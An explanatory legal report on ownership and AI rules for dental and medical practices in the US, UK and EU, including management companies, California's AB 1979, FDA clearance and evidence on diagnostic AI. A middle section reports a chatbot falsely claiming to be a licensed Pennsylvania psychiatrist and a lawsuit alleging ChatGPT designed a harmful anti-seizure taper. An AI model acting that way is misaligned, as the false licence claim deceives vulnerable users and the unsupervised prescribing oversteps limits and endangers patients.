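Oregon regulates medical and dental practices under separate statutes. Physicians must hold at least 51% of many medical practices, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon lawmakers vote to block rising corporate ownership of medical clinics* (2025). The Oregon Department of Justice's *Opinion Request OP-2001-1* (2001) interpreted the dental statute as letting a dentist work for a non-dentist employer in only three situations, including when a labour union owns and runs the clinic. North Carolina's dental board goes further than most and has reviewed management contracts since 2012.

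### How management companies work within the rule

In a state where only dentists may own dental offices, investors who want to run them can set up a management company, usually called a dental service organisation. A dentist forms a professional corporation, a type of company whose shares the law reserves wholly or mostly for licensed people. The corporation employs the dentists and hygienists and treats the patients. The investors' company supplies the receptionists, billing, marketing and often the equipment under a management contract, for a fee.

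The dentist who holds the shares is called a "friendly" owner because the management company expects her to cooperate. She usually also signs a share-transfer agreement, which lets the company choose the next owner even though it can't own the practice itself. According to Mintz, these agreements require her shares to pass to another clinician selected by the company if she dies, becomes disabled or loses her licence. Many also require a transfer in other circumstances, such as when the management contract ends.

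The size of the management company's fee affects who profits from the practice. If a practice has $400,000 left after its other costs, a flat fee of $250,000 leaves the owner $150,000 and a reason to manage well. A fee of $400,000 leaves her only her salary. Kutak Rock's *Recent Enforcement of Corporate Practice Laws* (2018) describes a medical practice whose management company charged 100% of the profits and imposed heavy penalties for leaving, an arrangement the court called a sham.

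Dental service organisations have grown quickly despite the doctrine. The share of US dentists affiliated with one rose from 7.2% in 2015 to 16.1% in 2026, according to Texas Dentists for Medicaid Reform's *The 20-year low* (2026), which reposts a Becker's article.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has begun to challenge the share-transfer agreement itself. In *Art Center Holdings*, a dispute between a medical practice and its management company, he argued that a company with the right to replace the owner effectively controls the whole practice. The appeal was still pending in July 2026. The California Medical Association warned the court that a strict ruling could cut practices off from capital and management expertise. Oregon permits these agreements only on conditions such as the owner's death, the loss of her licence or a breach of the management contract.

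### Decisions reserved to clinicians

Two laws from 2025 list the decisions that a company may not take over. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 351* (2025), known as SB 351, covers both physician and dental practices. It binds only private equity groups, hedge funds and the companies they control, although California's older ban still applies to everyone else. Oregon's SB 951 applies to management companies regardless of who invests in them, but it covers only medical practices. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 3410* (2025), which amended SB 951, defines the protected clinicians as physicians, nurse practitioners, physician associates and naturopaths, which leaves out dentists.

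| Subject | What investors may not do under California's SB 351 | What a management company may not have the final say on under Oregon's SB 951 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical care | Interfere with decisions on tests, referrals or treatment options | Clinical standards and policies |
| Visit length | Decide how many patients a clinician sees in a given period | How long a clinician may spend with a patient |
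| Staffing | Hire or dismiss clinical staff on grounds of competence, or decide clinicians' hours | Clinicians' hiring, schedules and pay, and clinical staffing levels |
| Coding and billing | Make coding and billing decisions | Diagnostic coding, and policies on billing and collection |
| Prices and insurers | Set the terms on which the practice contracts with insurers | Prices, and contracts with insurers |
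| Equipment | Approve the choice of equipment and supplies | Not listed separately |

The California and Oregon lists both include decisions that look managerial, such as choosing billing codes and, in Oregon, setting prices. Both also include the mixed decision of how long a cleaning visit should last, although only California's list applies to dental offices.

Oregon's prohibitions took effect in January 2026 for new arrangements and will apply to existing ones from January 2029, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Oregon Enacts Expansive Corporate Practice of Medicine Bill* (2025). Contract terms that violate the prohibitions are void, and clinicians who lose money can sue the management company.

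California's recent settlements show what conduct leads to enforcement. The state alleged that Carbon Health, which ran medical clinics, gave its management company "complete authority" over matters that included hiring, firing and paying clinicians. Mondaq's *California AG’s Carbon Health Settlement Raises The Stakes For MSO-PC Structures* puts the penalties at $4.4 million for the companies and $100,000 for a co-founder, and stresses that the case rested on the combined effect of several powers.

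The dental case concerned Aspen Dental, a management company with more than a thousand offices nationwide, including 19 in California. It offered hygienists $50 or $100 for each set of clear aligners they sold, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Settlement with Aspen Dental* (2026). These bonuses resemble production targets, which can push dentists to overtreat. Aspen agreed to pay $2 million in penalties and to stop basing its fees on practices' revenue, sales or profits. Neither company admitted liability. Saran, Scalzo and colleagues (2026), in *The Recent California AG Settlement Is a Wake-Up Call*, caution that some of the Attorney General's positions on Aspen may go beyond current California law, so some of the settlement's terms may not be legal requirements for other companies.

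### AI as an owner, director or signatory

American law does not recognise an AI system as a person, so an AI cannot own anything, including shares in a practice. It can't be a director either. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, requires every director to be a natural person (a human being). In Texas, the dental rules would also exclude an AI, because a director of a dental corporation needs a licence.

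An AI agent can commit a practice to a contract. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The contract binds the person or company that uses the software. If a practice's agent orders 3,000 gloves, the practice will generally have to pay for them, and the supplier has no claim against the agent.

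A founder might try to avoid these limits by creating a company whose internal rules require its human managers to follow an AI's instructions. The company would be a legal person, but it would have no dental licence and so could not own a practice in Texas or Florida. A state that licensed companies to treat patients through AI, as some reformers propose, would have to make an exception to its ownership rules.

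A dentist could also own all the shares and follow an AI's advice on every price, hire and opening hour. The corporate practice doctrine doesn't obviously forbid this, provided she can overrule or replace the software. Her position is weaker if the vendor sets the software's goals and she can't afford to end the contract. She would then resemble the physicians whom Ben Bowman, the majority leader of Oregon's House, described to his colleagues in 2025. Some of those physicians had never visited the clinics they owned on paper.

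The vendor might itself count as a management company. Oregon's definition covers any entity that, for payment and under a written agreement, provides a medical practice with payroll, human resources or other administrative services. A firm whose AI agent runs a clinic's diary and payroll could plausibly meet that definition, but one that sells a program for the clinic's own staff to operate seems less likely to. In California, whether SB 351 covers the vendor depends largely on its investors. McDermott Will & Schulte's *SB 351 Proposes to Codify Two Restrictive California Doctrines*, which analysed the bill before it passed, concluded that the bill's definition of a private equity group appears to include venture capital funds. Many AI start-ups depend on such funds, and SB 351 reaches companies that a fund directly controls, even in part.

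Oregon's SB 951 bans management companies from owning a majority of a practice's shares, but it exempts those that practise telemedicine and have no physical clinic in the state. The exemption could help companies offering AI care online. An exempt company still may not control clinical decisions, and the exemption doesn't remove ownership rules in other Oregon statutes.

### When software becomes control

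Neither SB 351 nor Oregon's list of forbidden controls mentions software. Both laws let a company advise a practice. SB 351 allows unlicensed companies to assist with coding, hiring and equipment if the dentist "retains the ultimate responsibility for, or approval of" those decisions. In Oregon, a company breaks the rule when it has the final say over a listed decision in a way that affects clinical decisions or care. A management company whose software sets visit lengths, staffing levels or diagnostic codes has therefore probably taken control if the clinicians can't change the result, but it is probably only advising if they receive the same output as suggestions and decide for themselves.

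One clause of the Aspen settlement shows the difference. Under the California Attorney General's *Stipulation for Entry of Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026), Aspen may not schedule any type of appointment until it has a written estimate of the time needed from the practice's owner or a licensed dentist the practice employs. For cleanings, a licensed hygienist may supply the estimate.

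Suppose Aspen had a program that predicted from past visits that a cleaning takes 42 minutes. In the lawful version, the program shows this figure to the hygienist. She sets 45 minutes for most patients and 60 for those with gum disease, because she knows they need longer. The program then books visits by her figures and alerts her if visits keep overrunning.

In the unlawful version, the company schedules 40 minutes for each cleaning at every office, because that fits twelve into an eight-hour day instead of eight. An owner who wants an hour needs the company's permission. The program and its prediction are the same in both versions, but in this one the company decides how much time the hygienist gets to measure a patient's gums.

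A harder case is an owner who approves fifty pre-filled estimates on the day she opens, and the program then revises them every month. Her signature might satisfy the clause at first, but the later figures come from the company. A regulator could check the program's logs to see whether she ever changed a number and whether the company kept the change. The settlement also bars Aspen from setting standard office hours by default if an owner doesn't specify her own.

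Coding is riskier to automate. SB 351 bars investors from being "delegated the power" to make coding and billing decisions, so a dentist can't hand that power to an investor-controlled company, even if she trusts its software. The company could suggest codes for her to approve. Using tools that assign codes autonomously would be harder to defend, because she would have to argue that she kept "ultimate responsibility" for codes she may never have read.

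SB 351's permission to advise covers coding, hiring and the other business matters on its list, but not how many patients a dentist sees or how many hours she works. Advice on visit numbers is probably still lawful, because the law forbids investors to determine the number and a suggestion doesn't determine it. An investor-owned company would be safer giving the practice owner data on waiting times and letting her choose the number.

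Aspen may still supply automated treatment-planning and billing systems, provided that they list each item and that patients sign the plan before treatment starts. It may also provide performance figures if the owner authorises them, but it may not encourage her staff to sell more. Showing the owner a dashboard could therefore be lawful, while showing it to hygienists with a sales ranking would not be. Holland & Knight's podcast *Clinical Independence In The Age Of AI And Private Capital*, featuring Bobby McNeill, an oral surgeon on the Texas dental board, warns that metrics and AI can subtly shape clinical decisions even where the legal documents leave the clinician in charge.

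### The British rules

British law places fewer limits on who may own a dental business and more emphasis on who directs it. Under the Dentists Act 1984, an individual generally has to be a registered dentist or dental care professional, such as a hygienist or dental nurse, to carry on the business of dentistry. A company may do so if a majority of its directors are registered. Breaking the rule is a criminal offence. The Act doesn't require shareholders to be dentists, so investors can own a British dental chain outright, whereas in Texas they would need a friendly dentist as the owner.

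A British dental company with five directors needs at least three who are registered dental professionals. An AI could not take any of the five seats, because it can't register and British law doesn't recognise it as a person. The directors could still rely on its advice.

In England, dental practices and most family doctors' practices must register with the Care Quality Commission, the health and care regulator. A practice that is a company or partnership must normally have a registered manager, a named person whom the regulator has approved to run the service. The manager needs good character and suitable skills and experience, but doesn't have to be a dentist or doctor. An AI agent could prepare the rotas and track complaints, but the manager would still be legally responsible for whether the practice met the regulations. American ownership rules put a clinician in charge of the business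 but don't necessarily require a named person to run it each day, so a state that expects more AI management might find the English requirement worth copying.

### Whether the rules protect patients or incomes

Critics of the corporate practice doctrine argue that it protects clinicians' incomes. If only dentists may own practices, they face fewer competitors, and a young dentist without savings has fewer ways to raise money for an office. Opponents of Oregon's bill included Amazon and providers who feared they would need corporate investment to stay open. The AMA lobbied for the doctrine, and a dentists' association defends North Carolina's contract reviews, which supports the suspicion of self-interest.

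Dentists who own practices also have a financial interest in treatment, and some of the Zurich dentists recommended an unnecessary filling despite being licensed. Supporters of ownership restrictions argue that companies behave worse. Bowman told the Oregon House that corporate purchases of clinics routinely bring higher costs and worse outcomes, and the North Carolina Dental Society's *Protect Dentist Ownership of Dental Practices* links non-dentist ownership to unnecessary procedures. Bowman and the society were both campaigning for restrictions, and neither claim shows how much of the harm comes from ownership itself.

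The better defence of the doctrine is that a licensed owner can lose her career, whereas a large company can treat a fine as a business cost. Aspen's $2 million penalty, for example, comes to only about $105,000 for each of its Californian offices. This argument is stronger for giving clinicians the final say over care than for reserving all the profits for them. In the AMA's *Behind Oregon’s first-in-nation law curbing corporate medicine*, Bowman similarly accepts partnerships with private equity firms as long as physicians make the decisions that affect patients.

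The objection that companies easily evade the rules is harder to answer, because the friendly-owner model exists to satisfy those rules on paper. The Federation of State Medical Boards has called for stronger enforcement in response. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the Federation wants regulators to pursue the companies that design improper arrangements instead of mainly punishing the doctors they employ.

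Oregon's law had its first court test in 2026, when a local group of more than 40 emergency doctors and physician assistants sued to stop ApolloMD, a national company, from replacing them. *In Oregon, doctors win fight to stop corporate control of practices* (Olgin, 2026) reports that the judge asked whether ApolloMD's structure was "a shell game". ApolloMD's chief executive denied that the company interferes with how its doctors practise. The hospital system dropped ApolloMD and kept the local group before the judge ruled, so the judge did not decide how much control a management company may keep in Oregon.

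## What the law counts as practising medicine or dentistry

A company that met every ownership rule would still need someone legally allowed to treat its patients. State practice acts set out who may do this, and the federal government separately regulates the safety of medical products. An AI system that treats patients can fall under both sets of rules, most of which predate such systems.

### Diagnosing, treating, prescribing and operating

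California's Medical Practice Act makes it an offence to practise medicine without a licence and covers anyone who "diagnoses, treats, operates for, or prescribes for any ailment". The state's Dental Practice Act defines dentistry as "the diagnosis or treatment, by surgery or other method, of diseases and lesions" of the teeth, gums, jaws and nearby structures. Someone who looks at a radiograph and decides a patient has decay is therefore practising dentistry as much as someone who drills the tooth.

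Under the dental definition, anyone who advertises as a dentist or manages a place where dental operations take place is also practising dentistry, even if they never examine a patient. Read literally, the clause on managing would make every unlicensed practice manager in California an offender, so it presumably concerns whoever is in charge of the office. An AI agent that ran a dental office for a company, with no dentist above it, would come much closer than those managers to what the clause forbids.

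Software can't commit these offences, because it is not a person. In its *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a bill on AI, the Medical Board of California says that only a licensed natural person may practise medicine and that AI may not diagnose or treat a patient. If software does diagnose or treat someone, a board can argue that the company behind it is practising medicine through it. The board can also discipline a doctor who let the software take her place.

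The acts are less clear about when information becomes a diagnosis. A website that explains that toothache with swelling can mean an infection isn't practising dentistry, because it describes a disease and not a particular patient. If a chatbot asks a man where it hurts, examines a photograph of his jaw and tells him he has an abscess and needs amoxicillin, it has made a diagnosis and chosen a treatment, even if a disclaimer says otherwise. Many real exchanges fall between these two cases.

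Doctors have a good deal of freedom to use AI. California's act doesn't forbid it, according to the Medical Board of California, and doesn't require a doctor to see the patient in person or in real time if remote care meets the standard of care. Before prescribing, the doctor must carry out an "appropriate prior examination" and have a medical reason for the drug, but state law accepts a questionnaire as the examination if a careful doctor would accept one. A doctor who reads an AI summary of a patient's answers and then chooses the treatment can therefore be practising lawfully.

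### Pennsylvania's case against a chatbot

On 1 May 2026, the Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine asked a state court to stop Character Technologies from practising medicine without a licence. The company runs Character.AI, where users create chatbot characters for other people to talk to. According to the board's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

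The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, the chatbot replied that this was within its remit as a doctor. It also said it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids people to practise medicine without a licence or to hold themselves out as authorised to do so. The board relies on false claims that Emilie, a Character.AI chatbot, made about its title and licence, so it doesn't have to show that the chatbot diagnosed anyone, gave wrong advice or injured a patient. Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer, according to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over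 Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*. The company argues that users who know a conversation is fiction can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

This appears to be the first time a state medical board has gone to court over a chatbot. The Hastings Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, an essay by two lawyers and a bioethicist, argues that the case will be a poor guide to later ones. Companies can train their chatbots not to claim a licence, and the lawsuit gives them a reason to. In June, however, *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reported that chatbots on five websites still claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licences.

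Once chatbots stop claiming licences, boards will have to show that a conversation amounted to medical practice. The Hastings essay explains why this is difficult in mental health, where talking is the treatment. A human therapist's work also has outward signs, such as an appointment and a fee, whereas a chatbot is always available and its flat-rate subscription covers help with homework as well as conversations about despair.

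A private lawsuit filed in California in October 2026 raises the question of conduct more directly. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, and that this was effectively practising medicine without a licence. Changing a particular patient's dose of a prescription drug is much closer to the core of medicine than a sympathetic chat about low mood.

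The Pennsylvania court may never decide whether a chatbot can practise medicine. The case was still pending in August (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, 2026, *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks*). Character Technologies has since entered bankruptcy, and by December it was seeking a judge's approval for two sales totalling $44.7 million (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). A buyer could remove characters like Emilie, and the board would then have no conduct left to stop.

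### State limits on AI therapy and professional titles

Some states have passed new laws for particular uses of AI instead of extending their older practice acts to cover them. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois and Nevada passed their laws in 2025 and the other five in 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026).

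The seven laws differ in what they forbid. Illinois bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions by itself, but lets licensed therapists use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes. The Hastings Center essay describes Tennessee's law as a narrower ban on the use of mental health titles. If that is right, a chatbot in Tennessee might lawfully counsel a grieving widower as long as it didn't call itself a therapist.

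California and Oregon also restrict the titles AI systems can use. Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has forbidden terms that falsely imply a healthcare licence, while Oregon's law protects nursing titles. A California dental office that named its telephone agent "Dr Amy" could violate AB 489 even if the agent only booked cleanings. These laws are easy to enforce because an investigator needs little more evidence than a screenshot. They do much less to restrict a chatbot that gives the same advice under the label "wellness companion".

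Companies often respond to such rules with disclaimers. New York's Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would stop them from escaping liability by telling users they are talking to a machine. Mondaq reports that the bill allows penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

### California's AB 1979

Another California law, AB 1979, regulates what AI may do in a medical practice, regardless of what the software is called. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). The law applies to health facilities such as hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices, according to the signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026).

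These organisations must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever AI output informs a patient's care. A clinic that gave its doctors ten seconds per case, or punished them for overruling the software, would probably break this rule. The text covers only the ability to exercise independent judgment, although Holland & Knight describes the law as requiring providers to exercise it. If a doctor has plenty of time but approves everything unread, she may fall below the standard of care. Her clinic has not obviously broken AB 1979, though, since she still had the ability to judge.

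The law also bans a practice from using AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or to "direct, guide, supervise, or instruct" unlicensed staff in performing one. Trainees working towards a licence may use AI tools as part of a supervised course.

Most office work falls outside the law. AB 1979 exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment, such as reminders. Its definition of clinical decision support also excludes booking, pre-visit materials and payments, but only to the extent that the software's work doesn't need a licence. An AI agent can therefore book a cleaning, but the practice can't safely rely on the booking exclusion if the agent decides that a caller with a swollen jaw can wait until Thursday.

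The first drafts went much further. The March version would have banned AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment, including assessing a patient's condition (California Assembly Committee on Health, *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, 2026). That would have outlawed much ordinary decision support. By 9 April, the ban covered only tasks in which AI replaced that judgment (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026).

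The 23 April version of the bill allowed AI to inform clinical decisions but not to be their sole basis, and required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgment when approving them. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) sets out the arguments over that draft. The California Nurses Association, which sponsored the bill, wanted a "human in command" and rejected having AI make decisions and clinicians sign them off. Opponents included the health system Kaiser Permanente and Epic, which makes patient record software. They argued that they would have to list, redesign or disable many tools already used in everyday care.

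The opponents won a large concession in July. According to a later analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, legislators deleted the rule against decisions based solely on AI output and replaced the duty to exercise judgment with the duty to preserve the ability to exercise it. They also added the ban on AI independently performing licensed functions. The nurses therefore kept a rule against software acting alone, but lost the clearest protection against a doctor who signs off on AI output without exercising judgment. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association, an earlier opponent, as neutral on the amended bill.

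Enforcement also became weaker. The July draft let the state penalise licensed hospitals and clinics under their licensing laws, but the signed text omits those penalties. It gives medical boards jurisdiction over physicians who break the law, and lets a licensing board seek a court order when a violation amounts to unlicensed practice. It also drops an earlier clause that made every violation "unfair competition". The Attorney General might still sue a hospital under California's general ban on unlawful business practices, but AB 1979 itself sets no fine for hospitals.

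It is unclear whether AB 1979 covers a private dental office. The law takes its definitions of "physician's office" and "group practice" from an older statute, which FindLaw reproduces, and both refer only to physicians. To be covered, a dental office would have to count as a "clinic", a term that includes organised outpatient facilities offering dental treatment but may not include a dentist's own practice. The California Dental Association opposed the bill, so it evidently expected it to affect its members. Even if AB 1979 does not apply to a dentist, the Dental Practice Act would still bar them from letting software diagnose decay by itself.

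### Akido's clinics as a test

Akido Labs, which runs medical clinics in southern California, uses AI in a way that comes close to both bans. MIT Technology Review described its method in September 2025. A medical assistant sits with the patient and asks questions that the company's software, ScopeAI, generates during the conversation. ScopeAI then lists likely diagnoses and proposes next steps, such as tests or drugs. A doctor reviews these suggestions afterwards and approves or corrects them.

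Akido probably doesn't violate the ban on AI independently performing licensed functions, because patients receive no diagnosis or prescription until the doctor approves it. Akido must also ensure that she can judge each case herself. If she reviewed a hundred visits in an eight-hour day, she would have less than five minutes for each. She would need to see the patient's answers as well as ScopeAI's conclusions, and be able to call the patient when something looked wrong.

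The ban on directing unlicensed staff is a bigger problem for Akido, because California doesn't license medical assistants. They may ask a patient why he has come. But if he mentions a tight chest, a doctor would ask whether it comes on with exercise, then choose her next question based on his answer. At Akido, ScopeAI chooses these follow-up questions and the medical assistant asks them. If choosing them is part of making a diagnosis, the software is guiding an unlicensed person through a licensed function. The doctor's later approval wouldn't change that, because this ban applies even when AI does not act independently.

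Akido can argue that the assistant only collects information, much as a questionnaire does, and that the doctor makes the diagnosis. This is plausible, and AB 1979 doesn't define where a clinical function begins. But the questions affect what the doctor learns. If ScopeAI never asks about exercise, the doctor might notice the gap in a full transcript but would easily miss it in a summary. Akido could reduce its legal risk by employing nurses to conduct the visits, because the ban covers only AI that directs unlicensed people.

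A dental company that copied this model in California would face another obstacle. According to a California Assembly (2023) analysis, the Dental Practice Act defines both "direct" and "general" supervision of dental procedures as based on instructions from a licensed dentist. An assistant who took instructions only from software would therefore lack lawful supervision.

### When software is a medical device

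According to Cooley (2026), a chatbot that makes medical claims can also draw scrutiny from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices. Federal law defines a device largely by its intended use, which the FDA determines mainly from the company's own claims. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease is usually a device. In 2016, Congress excluded administrative software, such as programs for billing and appointments, from the definition.

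The same statute exempts some decision support. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional and not to the patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

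A program that reads a patient's record, suggests a blood-pressure drug to the doctor and shows the guideline it relied on could meet all four criteria. Software that marks decay on a dental radiograph fails because it analyses an image, so its maker needs the FDA's permission to sell it. A chatbot that advises patients about their symptoms fails because no professional receives the advice.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its interpretation of these conditions. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave one answer instead of a list of options counted as a device. Under the new guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software is designed to meet the other conditions. In those cases, a company can sell a program that recommends a single drug to a doctor without first showing the FDA how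 often it is right. In California, the practice's duty under AB 1979 is then one of the few legal checks on how the doctor uses the program.

### From eye screening to insulin

The FDA permitted autonomous AI as early as April 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A staff member in a family doctor's office takes the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the images. In a study of 900 patients at ten sites, IDx-DR correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

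IDx-DR is used to answer one question about one disease, so everything it does could be tested before sale. It does not choose a treatment, and a specialist examines the patients it refers. The patients most at risk are those it wrongly clears, because they may wait a year for another check.

UpDoc's software, by contrast, changes patients' treatment. Its makers announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared it to help adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. Oxeon's *Are Doctors Getting Replaced?* describes it as the first cleared software device that has patients interact directly with a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Oxeon has invested in UpDoc, so its account is not independent.

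Patients speak or write to the system between appointments. It adjusts their insulin within limits set by their own doctor, orders follow-up blood tests and records everything in their notes. A doctor might allow the dose to rise by two units every three days until the morning blood sugar reaches a target, with an upper limit and an instruction to stop if the sugar falls too low. The system could then collect the readings and make each change without asking her again. Her instructions would work much like a standing order carried out by software.

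Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive and a practising doctor, compares this work to signing an order, which a junior doctor may do but a medical student may not. But he refuses to call the product an "AI doctor". The FDA's permission covers insulin for a defined group of patients, whereas a licence would let a junior doctor treat the same patients for pneumonia too.

UpDoc used the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. The FDA had previously cleared other software that adjusts insulin according to a doctor's plan, which may have made the process easier for UpDoc than it would be for a system that chose the treatment itself.

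### Licences for people, clearances for products

States and the FDA examine different things, and a system like UpDoc's has some features of each.

| | State licence | FDA clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | A person | A company, for one product |
| Evidence | Degree, examinations and clinical training | Tests of the product, or comparison with a similar one |
| Permission | Any act within the scope of practice | Sale for a stated use |
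| Response to errors | The board can restrict or revoke the licence | The FDA can seek a correction or recall |
| New abilities | The clinician can learn within the same licence | A major change may need a new clearance |

FDA clearance allows a company to sell its software but doesn't give the software a state licence, and AB 1979 has no exemption for FDA-cleared products. Choosing an insulin dose is part of prescribing, which the law reserves for licensed people, and Vakili speaks of AI agents that complete tasks "autonomously" on clinicians' behalf. UpDoc's first sites include UCSF Health in California, according to Oxeon, so the question of whether its software is practising medicine could arise there soon after the law takes effect.

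UCSF could reply that its doctor has already prescribed the whole range of doses and that the software only applies her rule. This seems the better reading when her limits are narrow and specific to the patient, but it is less convincing if she merely accepts the company's standard limits for everyone. The comparison with standing orders is also imperfect, because a nurse who adjusts insulin under one has her own licence and can be expected to notice if the patient sounds confused.

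IDx-DR is harder to reconcile with AB 1979, since the FDA authorised it because no clinician needs to interpret the images. If California allows only licensed people to interpret them, a clinic could break state law by using the product as the FDA intended. A doctor could confirm each result, but many family doctors are less skilled than eye specialists at reading retinal photographs, so this check might add little beyond formal approval.

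General chatbots can fall outside both systems. A company that disclaims any medical purpose can argue that its chatbot is not a medical device, and the title laws don't apply if the chatbot never claims a licence. But a patient may use it to decide whether to stop taking a drug. The practice acts could cover that conversation in principle, but boards would have to investigate conversations that nobody reports to them.

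Some proposals would bring licensing and product approval closer together. According to the Hastings Center essay, the FDA has shown interest in a review process for generative AI devices inspired by professional licensing. Utah has suspended some of its licensing rules for trials of AI that prescribes, and a bill in Congress would let AI qualify as a prescriber.

### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the company that makes a high-risk system and the practice that uses it. The company must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. The practice must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because European law requires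 an independent body to assess it before sale.

The duty doesn't require a clinician to approve every decision, and each member state still determines who may practise medicine or dentistry. The EU has also postponed the duty. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A dentist in Paris who buys software to read radiographs will therefore wait until August 2028 for these protections.

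## How well AI makes medical decisions by itself

Even where the law lets software make a clinical decision, a practice needs to know how often the software would be right. The evidence differs for each step of a visit. Suppose a woman sees her family doctor after a week of coughing and fever. The doctor asks about her symptoms and past illnesses (the history), listens to her chest (the examination) and concludes that she probably has pneumonia (the diagnosis). The doctor may then order an X-ray, prescribe an antibiotic, and call three days later to check that the fever has gone. An early mistake can cause later ones. If nobody asks about allergies, the doctor may diagnose her correctly but prescribe penicillin even though she is allergic to it.

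In August 2026, an essay in the medical journal JAMA argued that AI working alone could soon give better care than physicians, even those who use AI. Its authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, the chief executive of a health technology company, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. According to epocrates' summary, the essay draws on research published since January 2024 on tasks such as history taking, test selection and prescribing. But the comparisons highlighted in Medical Economics' report on the essay come from simulated examinations and difficult test cases, and studies of real patients support a much narrower claim.

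### Taking the history

The best evidence on history taking comes from tests of AMIE, a medical chatbot developed by Google. In an early experiment, actors played patients in 159 scenarios and typed their answers to AMIE or to one of 20 primary care physicians. Specialists who read the conversations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures. The format favoured AMIE, because doctors rarely take a history by typing and the actors had a prepared story.

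*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE on 100 real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston. Each patient had booked an urgent appointment and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the complaint, chose its questions to fill gaps in its working list of diagnoses, and summarised the answers so the patient could correct them. It then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A different physician watched every conversation on a shared screen, ready to stop it at any sign of harm.

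None of these supervisors stopped a conversation, but they spoke to patients three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Physicians who later rated the transcripts judged the past medical history inadequate in two of 98 cases and the medication history inadequate in one. The clinic's doctors compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student and said its summaries were often more detailed than the usual intake notes.

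Because every patient used AMIE, the study can't show whether a nurse or a good questionnaire would have done as well. Their cases were also probably easier than average. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, and anyone who lacked a computer or whose main language wasn't English. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but the participants tended to be younger. Many of the researchers work for Google.

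### Examining the patient

AMIE could not examine anyone, and no system described here can press on a painful abdomen and feel the muscles tighten. But AI can interpret the signal from an instrument that a person holds. The eye-screening software IDx-DR does this without a clinician, but only for one disease.

Even a good instrument may not improve care. In TRICORDER, a British trial in 205 family doctors' practices, about half the practices received an AI stethoscope that analyses heart sounds and electrical signals for signs of heart disease. After a year, those practices had not diagnosed more heart failure than the others, and many had stopped using the stethoscope regularly. Patients examined with it were about twice as likely to get a diagnosis as similar patients elsewhere, but staff had chosen whom to examine.

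### Diagnosing and choosing tests

In Boston, AMIE listed up to seven possible diagnoses for each patient. Brodeur and colleagues checked the patients' records eight weeks later and found that the list included the final diagnosis in 90% of 98 cases. The final diagnosis was among the top three in 75% of cases and came first in 56%. The 56% figure is more relevant to an AI treating patients alone, because it would have to act on one diagnosis instead of giving the list to a doctor who is about to examine the patient. However, some of the wrong first choices might have led to the same treatment as the correct diagnosis.

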